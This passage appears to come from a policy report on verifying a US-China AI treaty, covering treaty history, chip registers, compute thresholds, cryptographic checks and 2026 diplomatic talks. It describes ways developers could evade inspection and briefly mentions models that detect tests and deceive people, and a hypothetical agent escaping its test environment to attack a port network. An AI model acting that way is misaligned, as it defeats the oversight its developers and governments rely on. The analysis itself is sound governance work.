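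By 2019 eastern China's emissions had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes a year, slightly less than before the increase, and global emissions had dropped 26% in a single year. The damage to the ozone layer's recovery was small. The scientists' exposure of the problem probably helped reduce emissions, but emissions of related chemicals fell a year or two earlier, which suggests that production in eastern China was already declining in 2017 and 2018, partly before anyone had made the problem public.

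Remote detection worked because CFC-11 has no natural source and drifts across borders, where foreign scientists can measure it without China's permission. Legal production had also fallen almost to zero, so new emissions were suspicious. The apparent culprits were small companies breaking Chinese law, so Beijing could punish them without admitting that it had broken its own promise.

AI has no good equivalent to detecting CFC-11 in the air, because data centres emit nothing that reveals a forbidden training run. Outsiders can study the traces of a cyberattack, but only after someone has built the model behind it. Scientists also took years to trace the CFC-11 emissions, and a delay that long would matter more for AI because models improve every few months.

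### The American record

| Agreement | Checks | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test ban, 1996 | Monitoring stations, and on-site inspections once in force | Signed; Senate voted against ratification in 1999 | Signed, not ratified |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Inspections of missile bases and factories | Accepted Soviet, then Russian, inspectors; left in 2019 | Never a party |
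| Open Skies, 1992 | Unarmed observation flights over members' territory | Left in 2020 | Never a party |
| Biological weapons protocol, draft of 2001 | Declarations and visits to laboratories | Rejected the draft | Says it supports a protocol with verification |
| Paris climate agreement, 2015 | Expert review of national reports | Left in 2020, rejoined in 2021, left again in 2026 | Joined in 2016 and stayed |

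The United States has accepted much more intrusive inspection than China has. Under the INF Treaty, Soviet inspectors spent years monitoring the gates of a missile plant in Utah, while Americans did the same at a plant in Russia. China has never let a rival monitor one of its military sites in this way.

But the United States has also withdrawn from agreements more often than China. It had a serious reason to leave the INF Treaty, since it accused Russia of building a banned missile, and it made similar complaints about Russia under Open Skies. American officials also disliked the INF Treaty because it left China free to build missiles that the United States could not. The Chinese white paper blames "a certain country" for weakening arms control by withdrawing from agreements. It doesn't mention the Russian violations or that the INF limits didn't apply to China.

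America also limits inspections in treaties it has kept. Its law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country. America has never joined the Law of the Sea convention that it accuses China of violating, and in 1986 it rejected a World Court judgment in favour of Nicaragua. Chinese negotiators know this record and will reasonably ask whether America would still honour an AI treaty after its next election.

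### When has China agreed to inspection?

| Condition | Cases that fit | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Other major powers accept similar checks | Chemical weapons, nuclear safeguards, Paris reviews | China stayed in the Paris Agreement after the US left |
| Inspectors visit declared civilian sites | Chemical plants, nuclear safeguards | China also declared former chemical weapons factories |
| Detailed rules protect unrelated secrets | Chemical weapons | The test ban has such rules too, and China hasn't ratified it |
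| China gets something it wants | Nuclear trade, Japan's clean-up of old weapons | Its motives are partly guesswork |
| Blame would fall on companies, not the state | CFC-11 | China did the inspecting itself |

No condition is supported by more than three cases, and some are supported by only one. The Chemical Weapons Convention meets nearly all of the conditions, so we can't tell which one led China to join. If it was equal treatment, there is a good chance China would join an AI watchdog that inspected American and Chinese companies on the same terms. The chance would be much worse if China joined because chemical plants hold few important state secrets, since governments increasingly treat frontier AI models as military assets.

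China accepted nuclear safeguards and chemical inspections between 1985 and 2002, when it was poorer and wanted foreign technology and a place in international institutions. Under Xi Jinping it has accepted reviews of its climate reports and its nuclear regulator, but no new treaty that would send inspectors into sensitive sites. Countries have created few such treaties in that time, though, so this may reflect a lack of opportunities rather than a change of mind.

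The UN's rules for cyberspace show that an agreement can include China without providing for any inspection. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* says that UN experts produced 11 voluntary norms in 2015, which the General Assembly endorsed. The column concludes that such agreement is possible only when the main adversaries take part. That seems right, but adversaries also agree more easily when nobody will inspect them.

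An AI watchdog would probably need the right to visit undeclared sites more than any other power, and none of these cases tests it. China has accepted this right on paper in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member's territory. The other member can't simply refuse. When China signed in 1993, it declared that members must not abuse this right or use it to endanger China's sovereignty and security. No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows whether China would let the inspectors in.

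## How could compliance be checked, and which checks might Beijing accept?

Inspectors could count the chips in a declared data centre today, and outside testers already examine some finished models. But nobody can yet prove to a suspicious rival what thousands of chips have been computing, and small hidden data centres may be impossible to find. China would probably accept checks on commercial sites more readily than monitoring features built into foreign chips. The best evidence is Beijing's dispute with the American chip company Nvidia in July 2025.

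### What would inspectors check?

Under the rules proposed in 2026, a watchdog would have to find out whether anyone had trained a model above an agreed size without permission, and whether each new model had passed its tests before release. It would also have to check that dangerous models stayed on isolated machines and that companies reported their accidents.

The evidence available to inspectors depends on what they are checking. A large training run requires chips, electricity and cooling, some of which outsiders can observe. A model test produces only a score. Isolation depends on cables and settings that an operator can change in minutes, and an accident may leave no trace outside the company where it happened.

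Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, assume that companies would start by declaring which large groups of chips they own and what they run on them. Inspectors would then check four things: whether the company ran what it declared, whether that work followed the rules, whether the declared machines also did something else, and whether anyone has undeclared machines. A cheat would exploit the weakest of these checks, so the system is only about as strong as that check.

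Many of the current ideas go back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a Harvard paper whose title refers to a Google DeepMind model. Shavit observed that training a useful model and training a dangerous one take the same hardware and may differ only in code and data, so inspectors can't tell them apart by looking at a building. He proposed that chips keep limited logs of their activity, that developers keep records to explain those logs, and that governments track chips from the factory so that nobody can secretly stockpile them.

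### A training run of 10^26 operations

Suppose a treaty required permission for any training run above 10^26 operations, which is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. An American executive order of 2023, since revoked, used the same figure to decide which companies had to report their training. The number of chips follows from some simple arithmetic:

1. A chip like Nvidia's H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second. It spends much of its time waiting for data, so assume 40% use, or 4 × 10^14 operations a second.
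2. Dividing 10^26 by 4 × 10^14 gives 2.5 × 10^11 seconds of work for a single chip, or nearly 8,000 years.
3. A hundred days contain 8.64 million seconds, so finishing in that time takes about 29,000 chips.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that 10,000 such chips use about 10 megawatts (MW) of power. At that rate, the chips in the example need 29 MW, about as much as 24,000 American homes, and nearly all of that electricity becomes heat.

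The site's cooling equipment makes it detectable. Ten thousand chips fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, but they need cooling towers or large chillers normally found on much bigger buildings. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on one open study, in which a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a tiny sample, but a 29 MW site is well above the size at which the program began to fail, and intelligence agencies can presumably do better.

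Electricity records could support the satellite images, because a data centre draws power steadily day and night. But so do aluminium smelters and cryptocurrency mines, and some American cryptocurrency mines draw up to 500 MW. A foreign government would need spies or the local utility's cooperation to see the records.

None of this shows whether the chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

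### How the same run becomes harder to see

The example is fairly easy to detect because one company does all the work quickly in one place. The table covers cases where those conditions change, on the assumption that a developer loses no efficiency by spreading the work out.

| Version of the run | Chips at each site | Power at each site | Would satellites pick it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site, 100 days | 29,000 | 29 MW | Probably |
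| One site, one year | 7,900 | 8 MW | Doubtful |
| Ten sites, 100 days | 2,900 | 2.9 MW | Probably not |
| One site, 100 days, algorithms ten times better | 2,900 | 2.9 MW | Probably not |
| Ten sites, 100 days, algorithms ten times better | 290 | 0.3 MW | No |

The drawback of spreading the work is that chips in different places have to exchange data over slower connections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are far smaller than frontier ones, so this is a warning about where the technology is heading but doesn't prove that anyone could train a frontier model this way.

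Better algorithms are the more serious problem. If a developer can get the same abilities from a tenth of the computing, the run uses 10^25 operations and no longer needs permission. The watchdog would have to keep lowering its limit, and inspectors would have to look for smaller sites each time. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which would make training illegal above a limit, ranging from 10^27 operations down to 10^24. A developer could exceed the lowest limit in 100 days with 290 chips, which would fit in about three shipping containers.

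Developers can also improve a model after its main training run, or copy abilities from a larger model into a smaller one. A limit on single runs misses much of this work.

A watchdog could also try to control algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes an automated review of the code that companies run on monitored chips, to catch new methods they had developed in breach of an agreement. This would make it harder to develop a method on a small secret cluster and then use it on a large declared one, but it would not catch a developer who kept both stages secret.

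Even a successful pause would become harder to inspect over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause during which countries keep acquiring computing power. A country that cheats can then reach the level where AI development was paused sooner, and the others have less time to respond after they find out. Inspections that are frequent enough in the first year might be too infrequent by the third.

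### Counting chips and checking their records

Counting chips is probably more reliable than searching for buildings, because few companies can make advanced chips. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A register could give each chip an ID at the factory and record where it goes. Inspectors would then visit data centres and check the chips there against the register.

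A register that began at TSMC would have two large gaps. It would miss the chips that Chinese factories make for Huawei, so inspectors would need access to those factories too. It would also miss the millions of chips that companies have already bought. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. They think researchers could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million untraced. That would be enough for more than 30 runs like the one in the example, although many of those chips probably sit in small, legal collections.

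Once the chips are on a register, inspectors need to examine only a sample of them. Suppose a company declares 100,000 chips and secretly uses 29,000 of them for a forbidden run. If inspectors choose ten at random, the chance that they miss all the chips used in the run is 0.71^10, or about 3%. Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million chips to China. If 29,000 of those were used, inspectors would need to examine about 115 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. These samples are encouragingly small, but they are enough only if every chip is on the register and its log is accurate.

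Shavit's design is meant to make the logs hard to fake. A chip's built-in software would occasionally save a copy of the part of the model held in the chip's memory. The company would keep a record of the training run, including the data, the settings and earlier versions of the model. To check a saved copy, inspectors would repeat the short stretch of training that supposedly produced it. If the results matched closely, the record would very probably be genuine. If none of the company's records could explain the copy, inspectors would have good reason to suspect a secret run.

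Shavit presented this as a set of problems, which researchers haven't yet solved. Some have turned to devices outside the chip, which could work with hardware that companies already own. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measured the electric current that an Nvidia H200 drew during different kinds of work, including training hidden inside supposedly ordinary customer service. This is the right kind of experiment, because a cheat would try to hide training that way. Ansari reports that existing classifiers recognise AI training with 95% accuracy when the operator cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested them against operators who are trying to deceive them.

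### How could an inspector confirm a fact without seeing the model?

No leading company would willingly give foreign inspectors its model weights (the trained parameters), but inspectors don't necessarily need them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that relies on a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing the file changes the string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the file.

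Suppose inspectors want to confirm that a company used fewer than 10^26 operations. The check would go roughly like this:

1. During training, the company's equipment produces commitments to the code, the data and the model. The inspectors receive only these strings.
2. Later, the company sends the original files, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard together.
3. Computers there recalculate the strings. If they match, the company has supplied the real files and hasn't substituted something more innocent.
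4. A program that both sides have read in advance checks the training record and adds up the operations.
5. Only the answer leaves the building, which might be a single "yes" or "no".

Inspectors can also keep their test questions secret. Questions that test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may contain dangerous information, and a company that saw them in advance could train its model to pass.

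Some of the technology for checking compliance already works. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, the British AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected each other's code and then ran it on private data without revealing that data. They used confidential computing, a feature of recent chips that protects data even from the owner of the machine. Harack thinks this is probably good enough for commercial models but wouldn't rely on it against a determined attack by the United States or China. Ansari adds that current versions can't cover a whole frontier training run, which uses thousands of chips at once.

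The neutral data centre also doesn't exist. Building it would be partly a diplomatic problem, because each government would worry that the other had tampered with the equipment or chosen a location where it could seize the files.

### Tests, isolation and accidents

Outside testers usually question a model and read its answers, without seeing its weights or training data. This is the least intrusive way to check what a model can do before release. The watchdog would still have to confirm that the company released the model it had tested. Cryptographic commitments could help, because the watchdog could compare the strings produced from the tested and released versions, which should match.

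A good score on a safety test isn't conclusive, because TC260 has warned about models that detect tests. In remarks that MIRI collected, Andrew Yao has said that large models will deceive people once they become intelligent enough. Inspectors would have a better chance of noticing deception if they could examine a model's training as well as its answers.

To check that a model is isolated, a device could record everything that enters or leaves a group of chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to do this in which neither side has to trust the other's processors. If a model was supposed to have no outside connection, any internet traffic would be evidence of a violation. The design covers only declared machines, but most companies that promise isolation will presumably declare the machines involved.

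Accident reports depend much more on people. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest protecting and paying whistleblowers, and interviewing employees regularly in case their employer stops them from coming forward. Their model is the US securities regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. In one case involving the bank Merrill Lynch, three people shared $83 million.

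An international whistleblower program would be difficult to set up in China, where an engineer who told a foreign body about a secret project could be prosecuted for revealing state secrets. A hotline run by Chinese regulators would be safer for the engineer but less convincing to Washington. China did support paying for tips about illegal CFC-11 production, but those tips went to Chinese authorities and concerned private factories.

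Baker and colleagues also suggest putting pressure on governments by treating a failure to report a violation on their own territory as a sign of involvement, since they can usually notice one before an international inspector does. This seems too harsh as a general rule, because honest regulators miss violations. It would be fairer when the government already had clear evidence, such as a complaint from a victim.

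### Which methods are ready, and how much would they reveal?

Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that nobody could yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible. Ansari rates physical inspection as ready now. The two judgments are compatible because an inspector can count the chips in a data centre without being able to prove what those chips computed last month.

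Estimates of how long the technology would take to develop differ greatly between devices outside the chip and features inside it. Harack and colleagues think that companies could design, build and install outside devices after as little as several months of focused work. That seems optimistic for equipment that two rival governments would both have to approve, and Baker and colleagues note that researchers haven't yet built many of these technologies or properly tested them against attacks.

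New features inside chips would take much longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them, and another four years before enough of the world's chips had them. If chip companies started at the end of 2026, that point would come between 2032 and 2034, well after the 2028 date in OpenAI's June proposal.

The table shows how ready each method is and what it would expose. The intrusiveness ratings are judgments, because intrusiveness depends heavily on a method's design. They don't account for who controls the method.

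| Method | Ready? | Trade secrets at risk | Military exposure | Access to weights | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Now, for large sites | Almost none | Buildings, from outside | None | Low |
| Electricity data | Now, as a rough guide | Size of a site | Power use of bases | None | Low to medium |
| Chip register | Near term; customs data now | Who owns how many chips | Military purchases | None | Medium |
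| Chip location checks | Near term, in software | Very few | Rough location | None | Low |
| Data-centre inspection | Now | Equipment and layout | High if bases are included | None, with care | High |
| Sensors and network recorders | Months at best, probably years | Patterns of work, possibly data | High if bases are included | Possible if badly designed | Medium to high |
| Repeating parts of a training run | Needs research | Data and methods | Depends on the model | Needed, but a neutral site could hide them | High without protection |
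| New features inside chips | About 5 to 8 years | Potentially all of a chip's work | Wherever the chips are | Possible if badly designed | Very high |
| Outside model tests | Now | Abilities and weaknesses | Low for commercial models | Usually none | Medium |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Now | Whatever employees know | Potentially high | Unlikely | High |

Wasil and colleagues grouped the methods by whose permission they need, which matters as much as how intrusive they are. A government can study satellite images and customs records without permission. Inspections require the host's consent, and most of the hardware methods require agreement on chip design. The methods that need no permission mostly show where the computing power is. A watchdog would usually need the users' cooperation to learn what they do with it.

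### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market, to comply with American export limits. The Trump administration blocked its sale in April 2025 and reversed that decision in July. On 31 July, China's internet regulator, the CAC, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors, meaning hidden ways for an outsider to access or control the chips.

The CAC connected its concern to proposals in Washington. In May, Senator Tom Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to equip advanced chips with a way to verify their location. The administration's AI Action Plan, published eight days before the summons, also recommended exploring location checks. The CAC added that, according to American AI experts, Nvidia already had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely.

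Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors or kill switches. The CAC published no technical evidence of one, and the American proposals concerned future requirements, so they didn't show that the H20 had either. But the CAC's suspicion was hard to disprove. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can check the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, and the companies that design and make them keep the details secret. American inspectors would have the same problem with a Huawei chip.

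The location check would reveal very little. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that takes 10 milliseconds must come from a chip within 1,500 kilometres. Using several servers can narrow the location further. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

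Beijing fiercely opposed location checks, even though they are among the cheapest and least revealing hardware methods. It probably objected to who would have controlled them and why. American politicians wanted to use them to enforce a ban on selling chips to China, and China would have gained nothing from accepting them. Beijing was also worried about remote shutdown, a much greater power than tracking. Ansari expects many states to reject any system that lets one country switch off another's chips.

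In the weeks after the summons, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, which helped Chinese chipmakers. The security complaint may have been partly a pretext for this, or a way to gain an advantage in trade talks. Either motive would make the dispute weaker evidence about verification.

Nobody has offered Beijing a location check that covers American and Chinese chips equally and reports to an international body, so we don't know whether it would reject one. But the H20 dispute would make it much harder to persuade China to accept any monitoring feature inside an American chip, even if a treaty required it.

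Devices outside the chip avoid part of this problem. They don't need the most advanced manufacturing, so the two countries could make them together in an older factory. Each side could then take some apart to look for hidden functions. Each country could also use existing features on its own chips. Baker and colleagues list Huawei among the companies that have introduced or announced forms of confidential computing. China might trust Huawei's version, but the Americans would have to trust it too.

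### What do Chinese scholars say about verification?

The clearest Chinese support comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western scientists. At the September 2024 meeting in Venice, participants called for research that would let states verify safety claims made by developers and potentially by other states. The Chinese signatories included Yao, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu. Harack and colleagues cite the statement as evidence that scholars in several countries see a particular need for verification.

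IDAIS met again in Shanghai in July 2025, days before the CAC summoned Nvidia. Its statement asked governments to agree on red lines for AI behaviour that others could verify. Yao signed this one as well, along with Geoffrey Hinton.

These statements go further than anything the Chinese government has said. The scientists accept that one state may need proof of what happens in another, which is the basic idea behind inspection. But they wrote the statements jointly with Western colleagues who already favoured verification, and the people who attend such meetings are unlikely to be typical. The scientists also don't call in the statements for foreign inspectors to enter Chinese data centres.

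Official language is vaguer. At the UN Security Council in 2023, China's ambassador Zhang Jun called for stronger "detection and evaluation" throughout an AI system's life, in a speech that MIRI quotes. China's 2023 Initiative also supports developing technologies for AI governance. A Chinese official could cite either text to justify joint research on sensors or confidential computing. The official could also cite Xi Jinping's July 2026 call for technical monitoring, although Xi probably meant monitoring by Chinese authorities.

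Joint research would be a low-commitment way to find out whether the interest is real. In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Camp and Bachman (2025) recommended bringing more technical experts into unofficial talks between the two countries. They work at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory whose Cooperative Monitoring Center could help run such talks. Chinese and American engineers could meet there to attack the same prototype sensor, without either government promising to install it.

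### Which checks might Beijing accept?

China can't refuse satellite surveillance or stop foreigners from testing open-weight Chinese models after release, but its consent matters for every other check. Beijing's treaty record suggests it is most comfortable with detailed rules, inspections of declared civilian sites, and the same treatment for the other major powers.

Accident reports would probably be the easiest place to start, because a government controls the wording and doesn't have to admit inspectors. For the same reasons, they are weak evidence of compliance. Tests of commercial models before release also seem possible, especially if a Chinese institute ran them using methods other countries had agreed to recognise. Washington would want to be able to repeat the tests, and the British demonstration suggests how a company could allow that without handing over the model.

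Counting chips at declared commercial data centres would be a bigger step, but it resembles what Chinese chemical companies already accept. China might still refuse, because a full count would show the United States how many restricted chips had reached China despite the export controls, and perhaps which routes they had taken. Beijing would probably want a promise that inspectors wouldn't use the count to enforce those controls. American officials would find that promise hard to make while the controls remained in place.

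There is a reasonable chance that Beijing would accept sensors and network recorders if Chinese engineers helped design them and American data centres got the same ones. It is much less likely to accept new features inside foreign chips, and it would almost certainly reject remote shutdown by a foreign government. An off switch that needed the consent of several governments would be less threatening, but no one has worked out such a system in detail.

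Agreement on inspections is least likely for military sites. A government could put 29,000 chips on a base, declare the base off limits, and use the chips to train the model from the example. Harack and colleagues suggest keeping AI data centres away from other sensitive equipment, so that inspectors could visit the data centres without seeing that equipment. They also want research on data centres in containers, which inspectors could check and seal before an army moved them to a secret location. Both ideas would protect military secrets better than an ordinary inspection, but the army would first have to admit that it had the chips.

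## Would the United States and other AI powers accept the same rules?

Under Donald Trump, the United States would almost certainly refuse foreign inspection of its AI companies. His administration rejects international control of AI, prefers voluntary promises from American companies, and has said it won't slow down. It has agreed to discuss AI risks with China and to set up an incident channel, but by early December neither government had shown that the channel works. Most other AI powers would probably find a watchdog easier to accept, mainly because they have much less for inspectors to examine.

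The American position affects China's because Beijing has mostly accepted inspection when other major powers faced similar checks. Without the United States, a watchdog would inspect Chinese laboratories but not those in the country with far more AI computing power than any other. Chinese leaders are unlikely to agree to that, just as no American president would accept inspections that exempted China.

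### What Washington has ruled out

In September, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any centralised international control of AI, according to The Indian Express. After Trump's summit with Xi Jinping later that week, Kratsios wrote on X that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan (2026) quotes the post in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* and notes that Washington has also asked the G20 not to govern AI.

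He objects to a central authority, which leaves room for some cooperation. Two governments could share test methods or agree on what counts as an accident without giving anyone power over them. Washington might therefore accept Chris Lehane's idea of linking national safety institutes. The Call's institution would meet resistance once it had any power over its members, and a body that could order a slowdown would meet even more.

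On 29 September, Trump hosted technology executives at the White House and announced a voluntary accord. The companies promised to monitor their models internally, have a team verify that monitoring, hire outside auditors and set up independent board oversight. Trump called the promises "morally binding", but a company can break them without breaking the law. In June, the administration had issued an executive order and a presidential memorandum on AI security. Both promote tests of frontier models, according to Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. The Indian Express column therefore went a little too far in concluding that self-regulation is now American doctrine.

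The accord's use of outside auditors would help a watchdog most. Once American companies are used to showing auditors their records, an international body could ask to read the audits or help choose the auditors. For now, China has no reason to trust auditors whom American companies choose and pay.

Trump also has objections. After Xi left Washington in September, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He said China wanted to stop American progress because America was ahead by at least a year and perhaps two. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, as quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

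This is a more serious obstacle than his dislike of global bodies, because it applies to any inspection, including a private arrangement between the two countries. His objection is also reasonable, because if American methods are better, a Chinese inspector in California could learn more than an American inspector in Hangzhou. Cryptographic checks could hide most of those methods from inspectors, but they aren't ready for frontier training runs.

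At the Apec summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump again opposed "any form of globalist regulation". But he also said the technology had "some bad elements" and that "we have to watch it", according to VOA, the American government's broadcaster. He seems to accept oversight of AI as long as Americans do it.

His administration can also change its mind, as it did in October when it lifted its block on early British testing of American models. The change shows that the administration does not treat every foreign evaluator as a threat, though letting a close ally test a model is very different from letting China do it.

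### Companies and Congress

American AI companies have asked for more oversight than their government wants. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman have both written essays saying that their companies slowed internal development in recent months, and Altman said this had put his company at a real competitive disadvantage. The Free Press Journal reports that Amodei also proposed five principles for AI legislation, including a speed limit on AI systems that build their own successors. Several American AI companies have also signed Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call, although the US government didn't join at the launch.

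On 22 November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that he found it hard to imagine humanity controlling a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people. VOA reports that he urged researchers to leave the "default path", an appeal to his own profession rather than to governments.

The companies couldn't admit inspectors on their own. As the British case showed, the government can stop them from sharing a model with a friendly country's testers, and it would be much quicker to block sharing with China.

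Some members of Congress want to go further than the companies. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, responded to Wang's essay with a post calling for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. One representative's post is weak evidence of what Congress would do. A full treaty would need the support of two thirds of the senators voting, or 67 if all of them vote, and the Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999.

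A president can avoid a Senate vote by joining an agreement on his own authority, as Barack Obama did with the Paris climate agreement. But a later president can also leave without the Senate, and Donald Trump has left the Paris agreement twice. Chinese negotiators would want a more durable commitment before agreeing to open data centres to inspectors.

### Two years of talks between Washington and Beijing

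American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI and the Chinese about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. Biden and Xi issued their statement on nuclear weapons that November, but officials didn't hold another round of AI talks until more than two years after Geneva.

Trump and Xi agreed to restart it when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Xiao, who is deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University, describes how relations worsened over the summer that followed:

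- After Moonshot released Kimi K3, people in Washington accused Chinese companies of distilling American models, meaning that they had trained their own models on the answers of American ones.
- Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, floated sanctions against Chinese AI companies. China's commerce ministry accused the Americans of double standards.
- China's national database of software flaws reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba banned its staff from using the model.

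Bessent was also in charge of the AI talks. He and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, held the first session in September, the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington. China's commerce ministry confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) that the session was part of the two countries' regular trade negotiations. The ministry called it the first dialogue on AI, presumably not counting the Geneva talks held under Biden.

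Running the dialogue through the trade talks gives it senior officials and regular meetings. But a dispute over tariffs or coal purchases could then delay work on the AI incident channel. Neither Bessent nor He has a background in AI safety, though their staff may.

At the summit, the presidents agreed to establish the dialogue formally, hold another session in November and create the incident channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that some people had compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Trump doesn't seem to have considered AI the main topic of the summit. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, he told reporters both that he and Xi had discussed AI at length and that they hadn't spent much time on it.

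Bessent gave the most detailed American agenda in New York on 10 November. He expected the United States and China to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command", and to set up a direct way to warn each other of serious incidents. He wanted to prevent a "misunderstanding between our two systems", but said nobody should have illusions about their differences. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report republished by ChinaTechNews.com, has the fullest account.

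China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner. Phoenix Television's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reports that he talked about expanding cooperation in trade, technology and culture, and it mentions no proposals from him on AI safety. This fits Xiao's complaint that Beijing has asked for technical talks without publishing an agenda, which leaves the Americans to write most of it.

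Xiao had also advised both governments not to impose new technology restrictions just before a session. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres.

### What did they agree in Shenzhen?

Bessent announced the main AI result on television the day after the meeting on 19 November. Neither government has published a text of the agreement, so his exact words matter. He first told CNBC that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

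His first version of the promise would cover a drone choosing a target, but his second would let a general approve an operation in the morning and leave software to choose every target for the rest of the day. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the same question of whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation.

Chinese state media published a vaguer report, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and make sure that AI "remains under human control" (Xinhua, as relayed by Rediff, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's account didn't mention limits on military systems.

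China may have agreed to what Bessent described but preferred not to publish it, or Bessent may have presented a general remark by Xi as a military commitment. Either way, neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. Outsiders can't tell from a missile's flight whether a person approved the launch, so checking would probably require access to military records, one of the last things either government would allow.

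The published accounts of September and November compare as follows.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Discuss risks and benefits |
| Incident channel | Agreed | Agreed |
| Which incidents count | Not defined | Not defined |
| Next session | By November 2026 | November 2026 |
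| Agenda | Testing before release, human control, alerts (Bessent) | No specific topics in the public summary |
| Military AI, November | No major operation without a human involved (Bessent) | AI should stay under human control; no military limits mentioned |

The United States and China have given different accounts of whether they agreed on a new name for AI. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, and the White House said both countries had agreed to use his term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). A Chinese spokesperson said only that Beijing respected the American wording, and China kept calling the technology AI. The dispute over the name is mostly harmless, but the two governments could easily do the same with a rule that burdens one of them.

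### Did the November session take place?

The United States and other AI powers probably would not accept the same rules in November, although the public evidence doesn't settle it. As of 17 November, the US and Chinese governments had still not announced a date for their AI talks, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News then reported that both sides had confirmed a session for the 27th. On the 24th, a caption in Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, still described the session as due that month.

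No announcement of a meeting on the 27th appears to have followed, and in early December The Free Press Journal still called the dialogue's status unclear.

The silence is more suspicious because Beijing publicised a much more routine meeting that week. American and Chinese officials discussed farm trade in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and the Chinese commerce ministry announced it the next day, according to Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola*. The AI dialogue is part of the same trade negotiations, so one would expect a similar announcement.

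The officials may have met privately, since both governments could have good reasons to keep early technical talks quiet, or they may have postponed the session. United Daily News gave the deadline as the fourth quarter, and Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 in Miami in December. A delay of a few weeks would mean little. If the G20 passed without a date for the talks, it would be fair to conclude that AI safety had become a low priority for at least one of the two governments.

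### What an incident channel needs

A channel for reporting AI incidents between Beijing and Washington can fail at several points. If an experimental agent at a Chinese company escaped its test environment and broke into the network of an American port, the company would have to notice and tell its government. Officials in Beijing would have to decide that the incident was serious enough to report, find the right person in Washington, and explain it before the Americans concluded that China had attacked them. The Americans would then have to believe the explanation.

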